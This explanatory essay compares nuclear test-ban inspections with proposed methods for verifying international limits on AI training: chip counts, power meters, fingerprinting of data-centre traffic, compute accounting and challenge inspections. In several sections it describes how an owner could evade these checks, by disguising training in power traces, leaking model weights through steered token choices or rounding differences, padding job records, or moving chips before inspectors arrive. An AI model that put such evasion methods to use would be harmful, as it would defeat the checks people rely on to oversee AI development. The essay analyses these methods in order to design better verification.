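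The schedule is tight because the evidence fades. Aftershocks continue as the ground around an underground explosion cracks and settles, but they become rarer every day. Sixty days after a test, only about one atom of xenon-133 in 2,800 is left. Argon-37 decays more slowly, and 30 percent of it remains.

Inspectors have to begin with the less intrusive methods and can use more intrusive ones later. In the first 25 days, CTBTO rules allow them to fly over the area, photograph it in visible and infrared light, measure gamma radiation, take environmental samples and record aftershocks. Photographs may show disturbed earth, and the aftershocks show where to look for escaping gas.

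So far the CTBTO has only rehearsed inspections. It held full-scale exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. In Jordan, more than 200 people spent five weeks searching 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for the site of a simulated explosion. They also mapped the area's magnetic and gravity fields, according to EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections*.

The latest exercise, in Namibia, was scheduled from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) describes how the teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. The N$150 million cost in its headline is roughly nine million US dollars.

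Floyd explained the set-up in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One group played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. The planted evidence contained no nuclear material. Such an exercise tests equipment and procedure well, but it is a weaker test of how inspectors would fare against a government really trying to mislead them.

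Under the treaty, the monitoring network narrows the search from the whole Earth to an area about half a million times smaller, and inspectors find out what happened there. For AI, remote sensing would also show inspectors where to look, but it can already identify the exact building. Inspectors would then have to establish what the machines inside are doing.

Instruments for detecting AI training would also have to be in place earlier, because a finished run leaves no physical trace in the chips that did it, whereas a bomb leaves a cavity and radioactive gas. The run's main product is a file that can fit on a few disks. An inspector who arrived a month later would depend on records, so most proposals for AI involve instruments that stay on site and run continuously.

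### From the fence to the chip

The table lists places where inspectors could take measurements, starting with the one farthest from the chips.

| Place | What inspectors measure | Question it answers | Access they need | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Heat, vehicles, shipments | Is the site running, and are chips leaving? | Cameras and sensors at the gates | Deliveries, staff movements | Available |
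| Power feed | Total power, several times a second | Is a large synchronised training run under way? | A meter on every supply cable | How busy the site is | Meters exist, method tested in simulations |
| Outside network cable | Fingerprints of the data going in and out | Do the declared jobs explain the output? | A device on every link | Customers' data and models, if the device leaks | Design |
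| Rack | Number, type and wiring of chips | Does the hardware match the declaration? | Entry to every hall | Layout, hardware designs | Available |
| Chip | Supply current, activity records | What work is this chip doing? | A probe in the server, or a modified chip | Model designs, users' text | Laboratory tests |

Inspectors can learn more specific things by measuring closer to the chip, but those measurements can also reveal more confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical emissions from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Others reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. An owner would therefore want to limit what an inspector's instrument can record, and the inspector would want proof that the owner hasn't tampered with the instrument.

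### Counting chips and looking for hidden rooms

Inspectors could start counting chips at once. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech procedure in which inspectors visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave.

A count of the chips has to start from a declaration that inspectors can check, so the owner would give them floor plans and a list of chips with serial numbers. Inspectors could measure the building to look for space missing from the plans, then follow the power cables and cooling pipes to see whether any lead to an undeclared room.

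A power meter could also help check the declared number of chips. Suppose an owner declares 80,000 H100-equivalents, which should need about 96 megawatts at 1.2 kilowatts each, but the site draws 120 megawatts when all of them are busy. The extra 24 megawatts could run another 20,000 chips. A smaller discrepancy would be weaker evidence of undeclared chips, because cooling needs change with the weather. An uncertainty of 5 percent in the expected power could hide about 4,000 chips, and the meter would not detect a hidden room with its own generator.

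Inspectors can check the serial numbers by opening a random sample of servers. If 1 percent of the servers don't match the list, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the site has 10,000 servers or 100,000.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but says it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale consider that level not yet feasible. Inspectors can therefore count chips today but can't yet provide the strongest assurance that the chips are what they appear to be.

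An agreement could also restrict the wiring between racks. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry enough data for answers to users but too little for ordinary training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the owner's code. Existing equipment would probably need only minor modifications.

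Newer training methods make this less secure. If each chip in a group produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token is about four bytes of text, the group needs an outside connection of roughly 8 megabits a second. Participants in the Covenant-72B run exchanged about 2 gigabytes at a time, which such a connection could send in a little over half an hour. Limiting the connection to that rate would slow such training, perhaps severely, but would not prevent it. The limit would also have to be strict, because many services wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and a limit high enough to allow for that would let the same 2 gigabytes through in about 40 seconds.

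### Measuring power to classify the work

A meter on the main power supply would be the least intrusive instrument that could identify training. Kimpson and colleagues envisage clamping it around the input cable and sealing it so the owner can't tamper with it. Using simulated recordings, they tested eight ways an owner could disguise a training run. The most effective, which varies the amount of work per step, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, though most of these runs could still be detected from a full day's data. This method also more than tripled the computing needed in some experiments.

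In Kimpson and colleagues' standard simulation, the chips' power swings reach the meter unchanged. At a real site, equipment between the chips and the meter could smooth out these swings, including batteries that grid companies want for other reasons. Inspectors could place meters between the chips and the batteries, but this would require access farther inside the building.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 openly available AI models, each in both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They trained a program to sort the recordings, then tested it on AI models it had not been trained on. It was right 97 percent of the time.

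Training is recognizable because, unlike inference, it updates the model's numbers at the end of each step. The chip spends most of the update moving data to and from memory rather than calculating, so its power briefly dips. Most of the useful signal is below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy hardly fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. An inspector could therefore use a much slower probe, which would presumably reveal less about the model.

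They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. A program that had learned from three of the disguises recognised the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added numbers, a form of training called low-rank adaptation that needs little computing. The program detected this disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, and a special rule for spotting the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

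These results come from one chip and from models with at most 21 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The recordings were also made in a laboratory, so they don't show whether inspectors could install and guard thousands of probes at a working site. But a large run uses many chips at once, so inspectors might not need a probe on each. If a secret run used 5 percent of a site's chips, 60 probes placed at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the owner knew which chips had probes, it could train on the others. With errors in 3 percent of recordings, 60 probes would produce about two mistakes in each round, so inspectors would need repeated recordings before accusing anyone.

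A chip's own sensors are a cheaper alternative. Rahman and Tajdari used them to classify 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 of other kinds. The method adds no hardware or delay. But the readings pass through software the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could replay earlier readings from an approved job while running something else.

Inspectors may also want to confirm that a chip is doing the specific job its owner declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) addresses this harder problem with the same kind of measurement.

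### Fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves

A model trained in secret is of limited use if it can't leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would let inspectors check everything a data centre sends out without reading it. The device relies on hashes, which are short numbers calculated from pieces of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

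The procedure has five steps:

1. Technicians route every cable between the data centre and the outside world through the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's label that could carry a hidden message. It fills them with random numbers that the owner and the inspector generate together, so neither can choose them.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets could also carry a message.
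4. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspector. A piece of glass splits the light in the fibre, so the owner receives a copy and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The owner stores the original data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that a declared job produced them.

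Each side can watch what the other's components do, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other. This is an advantage because, according to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single technique is enough to prove that a capable state hasn't sabotaged a processor.

The biggest leak they found is in the answers of AI models. A model often chooses its words partly at random, and an owner could steer those choices to encode a message. After the best available checks, about 0.1 bits per token remain. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak:

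200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the owner controls every answer from a fully occupied site. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, so that inspectors can demand identical output. Other channels are much smaller. Falsely reporting hardware failures, for instance, would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

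Nobody has built the whole device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to reach the speed of such a link, since other researchers have built similar filters that run at full speed. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

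The larger difficulty is making sure data has no other way out of the building. A radio transmitter, a signal in the power line or an employee with a disk could bypass the device. A secret model could also do useful work without leaving the building, such as designing a better algorithm, and the result might be short enough to pass through a small leak.

### Keeping records and re-running a sample

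The most ambitious proposals would have an owner account for everything its chips did. The procedure, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, combines a record of past work with spot checks:

1. While a job is running, the owner records which chips worked on it and when. It also saves the code, the data and periodic snapshots of the model.
2. Someone other than the owner receives a hash of each record at the time. The owner can't alter the record later without the change being obvious.
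3. The inspector chooses some records at random, and the owner supplies the contents to a computer that both sides trust.
4. That computer starts from one snapshot, repeats the recorded work and compares the result with the next snapshot.
5. The inspector adds up the confirmed work and checks whether the remaining chip time is enough for a forbidden run.

Random sampling works here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the site, so a fairly small trusted computer could check a very large data centre.

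Small gaps matter in the final step. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and its owner accounts for 99 percent of their time in a 30-day month. The unexplained 1 percent is 720,000 chip-hours. At 40 percent of maximum speed, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to reach the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. A run at the 10²⁷ threshold would need a thousand times as much, so the same records could verify compliance with that limit but not with the strictest one.

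An owner might also exaggerate how long a genuine job took. If a job needs 50,000 chip-hours and the records show 60,000, the owner could use the other 10,000 for secret work, and re-running the job would still give the right answer. Inspectors would need to know how fast the job could have run on those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved research problem, along with how to recognise code and data that an owner has designed to pass a partial re-run.

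Exact comparison is hard because computers round their results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so an honest re-run can differ slightly from the original. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a dishonest owner can hide information in them.

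This problem has become smaller. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many inference programs already give identical results if the chips, software and number of requests handled together are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. Inspectors would still need a detailed record of the original conditions.

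The trusted computer is the hardest part to supply. A state would have to send its most valuable models and data to a place where a rival's experts had checked the machines, and be sure none of it could leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Cankaya has proposed an alternative, which is to re-run the work on ordinary chips that nobody trusts and control every cable leading out of the room.

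### What three reports consider feasible

Three long reports from 2024 and 2025 assess these methods as a whole.

| Report | Possible at once | Possible later | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Visits, chip counts, cameras | Most technical methods, after years of research | Strong political will, physical access, cheating by well-resourced states |
| Harack and colleagues | Pooling resources for a shared goal | Rules on data-centre computing, within about five years of serious effort | Small sites and secret military uses also need checking |
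| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network taps, sensors, once research has solved the listed problems | Rules cover thousands of AI chips used for several months |

Scher and Thiergart are the most willing to rely on inspectors where technology isn't ready. They think inspectors with enough access can often replace missing devices, so states could verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon. But they consider it difficult to verify that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. One device they find promising is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control the chip's communication with other chips, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then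 add it to existing chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all parties have checked. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can easily divide a run among distant sites, algorithms improve quickly, and an agreement must cover even the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies. A scheme that works in these conditions should also work in easier ones. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

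Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two work outside the chips, one using network taps and the other using sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The study draws on 18 expert interviews and offers a plausible solution to every problem it identifies. But Baker and colleagues warn that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

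The reports differ on how inspectors could use power measurements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could classify work from its power use if a state were determined to hide it. Baker and colleagues propose the more modest use of estimating how much computing took place and comparing the total with the declared jobs. The 2026 experiments make classification look more promising than Scher and Thiergart expected, though neither took place in a working data centre.

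A deeper disagreement concerns scope. Baker and colleagues exclude activities that use fewer than thousands of chips, which exempts universities and small companies from verification. Harack and colleagues assume that rules will have to cover small sites too. If better algorithms and training split across sites keep lowering the size of a dangerous run, Baker and colleagues' limit will become harder to defend, and more sites will need special hardware.

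All three reports conclude that states could eventually verify limits on large data centres. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because Scher also co-wrote Harack's report and Miles Brundage co-wrote both Harack's and Baker's.

### The sites nobody declared

Meters, taps and records at declared sites would not detect chips anywhere else, even if they worked perfectly. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate goal, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design. Inspections at declared sites can help indirectly by making the chip count more accurate, so that missing chips become noticeable.

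Challenge inspections, like those of the test ban, would let one state demand access to a suspected site in another. Warm equipment, a large new power connection or a shipment of chips without a known destination could prompt the request. But the test ban's six-day wait would be too long, because a crew could remove the chips in that time, though nobody could remove an underground cavity. A thousand H100s fill only about 125 standard servers, which could be unplugged and loaded onto trucks in much less than six days. Inspectors might then find an empty hall with far too much power and cooling for its stated purpose, which would be suspicious but would not prove that anyone had trained a model there.

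The owner could also refuse to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation, so other states would not have to prove what was inside.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Intelligence agencies can search without permission, using informers and intercepted messages, but other countries have difficulty checking their findings because publishing the evidence may expose its source. A challenge inspection could solve that problem if it happened quickly enough, because the intelligence agency would only have to name a building and the inspectors could report their findings to everyone.
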